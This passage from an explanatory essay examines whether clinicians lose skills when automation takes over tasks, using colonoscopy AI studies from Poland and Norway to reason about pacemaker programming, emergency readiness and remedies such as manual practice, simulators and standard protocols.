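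Professional societies accept company staff as technical helpers but not as decision-makers. Haines, Austin and colleagues, in *Heart Rhythm Society Policy Statement Update* (January 2023), set these limits:

- In a clinic, representatives should work only under supervision. The supervisor may be elsewhere if reachable, but a trained health worker should be present.
- Around surgery, they should change a setting only if the responsible clinician has requested that specific change and is available at once, in person or remotely.
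- They should not routinely review the data that devices transmit.
- They may help remotely without supervision only in rare emergencies, when delay would lead to death or serious injury.

The 2023 international consensus on remote clinics says that company staff should not sort data for a clinic or replace its qualified personnel, as HMP Global Learning Network reports. But it makes companies responsible for training clinic staff.

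These rules define who is responsible, but a clinician can follow them without knowing much about pacing. During surgery, the responsible clinician may be an anaesthetist, who can formally request whatever the manufacturer's representative suggests. An adaptive pacemaker would increase this reliance on the manufacturer if only its staff understood the device's learning rule.

### The colonoscopy study

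The main clinical study of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

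The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The comparison was not randomised, and Sánchez lists trends over time, the season and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Budzyń and colleagues point out that Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. This increase is a serious complication because doctors may have missed more when they were busier.

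The decline was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a change that chance could easily explain. The five women therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the missing detections. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started high, as would be expected if those early results were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall.

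Three groups of doctors responded in letters to the journal. One group, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, preferred the term "skill reallocation", since a doctor who relies on AI to spot growths may spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials. They pointed to aviation, where heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying.

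A larger, prospective study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the levels in the table are not comparable between countries.

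| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, with AI still in use on other days |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after removal of the AI |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after removal of the AI |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. Their result does not rule out a real loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The AI had not helped these doctors, so perhaps they had paid it little attention and formed no habits to unlearn. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

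*Reply to Henry and East* (February 2026) defends another observational study, which found no decline in detection and no evidence of deskilling. It accepts that the studies so far differ too much in length, population and method to settle whether deskilling occurs.

The colonoscopy results suggest that deskilling is plausible with pacemakers too, but they don't show how large the effect would be. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to lose an ability within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less focused and less motivated, which a clinic could probably reverse faster than a true loss of skill. Doctors who use AI in colonoscopy still do the whole examination, whereas capture management can take over the threshold test from pacemaker technicians for years. Nobody seems to have measured how well technicians do that test after a long break.

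### When the automation has failed

Loss of skill through disuse matters most in emergencies. Suppose eight staff follow 1,700 pacemaker patients, and each year one patient in 1,000 has a dangerous loss of pacing that the device can't resolve. Each staff member would deal with such a case about once in five years, with or without automation. Before automation, each might also have done about 210 manual threshold tests a year, watching for a pulse that fails to capture, which is the main sign of such an emergency. If devices take over 95% of the tests, each person does only about 11 a year and gets far less practice at recognising that sign.

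The cases that reach staff are also harder. A device that can raise its own voltage corrects simple failures itself, so staff see the cases where the automatic correction failed or the device's records are misleading. If the patient is pacemaker-dependent, staff may have only seconds to act, and the company representative may be unavailable.

Practice on ordinary cases would not teach staff, for example, that a magnet has no effect in Safety Mode. They need to have read that beforehand or be able to look it up at once.

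### Remedies and their evidence

Periodic manual work is the cheapest remedy. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that practice alone is enough, because its doctors did 47% of their later examinations without AI and their unassisted results still got worse. Unassisted work may need feedback to be useful. A pacemaker clinic can easily provide this by having the technician measure the threshold by hand at the yearly visit and write it down before looking at the device's value. Comparing the two values checks both the technician's measurement and the device's.

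Practising whole programming decisions is slower but seems fairly safe. In *Personalised reprogramming to prevent progressive pacemaker-related left ventricular dysfunction*, a randomised trial, none of the 50 patients assigned to individual reprogramming reported harm from it. With so few patients, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 6%.

Simulators are the only practical way to rehearse a failure that each staff member sees once in five years. No trial seems to have tested them for pacemaker programming, so nobody knows how often staff would need a refresher. A good exercise would include a misleading device log, since a failed pulse is much easier to recognise when the screen shows that pulses are failing.

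Publishing descriptions of algorithms addresses the lack of information but is not enough. The manufacturer's manual already described the switch to right-sided pacing that caused the nightly pauses. Clinicians need the few dangerous behaviors listed side by side for all manufacturers. The *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (2019) does something similar for defibrillators by translating its recommendations into settings for each manufacturer's devices. A pacemaker version could list what each automatic test does to pacing while it runs. For a device that learns, it could describe only the learning method and its limits, so the clinic would have to read the current rule from the device.

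A protocol can also replace individual judgement where one setting suits most patients. In *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, one hospital applied standard detection settings to defibrillators, and patients received fewer inappropriate treatments than earlier patients had, with similar rates of fainting and death. Protocols are the best-supported of these remedies, although this comparison was not randomised. A protocol would have helped the young patients in Antalya, since a rule linking the upper rate to age is easy to follow, but it can't cover a fault that nobody foresaw.

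Specialist centres would concentrate experience. At the rate assumed above, a centre that supported 20 such clinics would see 34 of the dangerous cases a year, while a single clinic would see one or two. There is little direct evidence that concentrating experience improves outcomes in pacing, and doing so would leave the local clinics with even less practice. A remote expert also needs someone at the bedside who can keep the patient alive and connect the programmer. The arrangement makes most sense for puzzling cases that can wait an hour, provided the experts do not work for the manufacturer.

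### Which skills can safely lapse

In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% of those without it in the same months. These figures do not support the premise that AI does the job better than people, which is the basis for arguing that the loss of skill may not matter. In expert comments on the study published by the Science Media Centre, one contributor put that argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified" and replied that an unsupervised AI could repeat its own mistakes on a massive scale.

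Van de Sande and colleagues make the argument more carefully. They compare AI with calculators and autopilots, and hold that reallocating skill becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities needed when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. For a pacemaker, a skill can lapse if four conditions hold:

1. The device does the task at least as well as a practised person, including in patients with unusual leads.
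2. It notices when it has failed, and its fallback keeps the patient safe without skilled help.
3. Someone who still has the skill can step in before the patient comes to harm.
4. Staff do not need the skill for another task, such as checking the device's proposals.

Even when automation is clearly better, keeping staff practised at manual programming may be worth the cost. Suppose that manual adjustment leads to 10 serious injuries a year in some group of patients. An automatic routine prevents all of these but fails dangerously five times a year. If practised staff rescue four of the five patients and unpractised staff rescue two, the routine leads to one injury a year with practised staff and three with unpractised staff. Both are much better than 10, so the clinic should use the routine either way. Whether it should also pay for training depends on whether preventing two more injuries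 a year is worth the money.

In patients with ordinary leads and a device that checks every beat and can send a backup pulse, stepping the voltage down by hand nearly meets the conditions for letting a skill lapse. Recognising a failed pulse on a heart recording does not meet them, because staff need that skill to check the device and to deal with emergencies. Choosing a heart rate for a particular person does not meet them either, because a pacemaker can't detect that a 30-year-old would like to run. Somebody in the clinic has to ask and know which setting to change.
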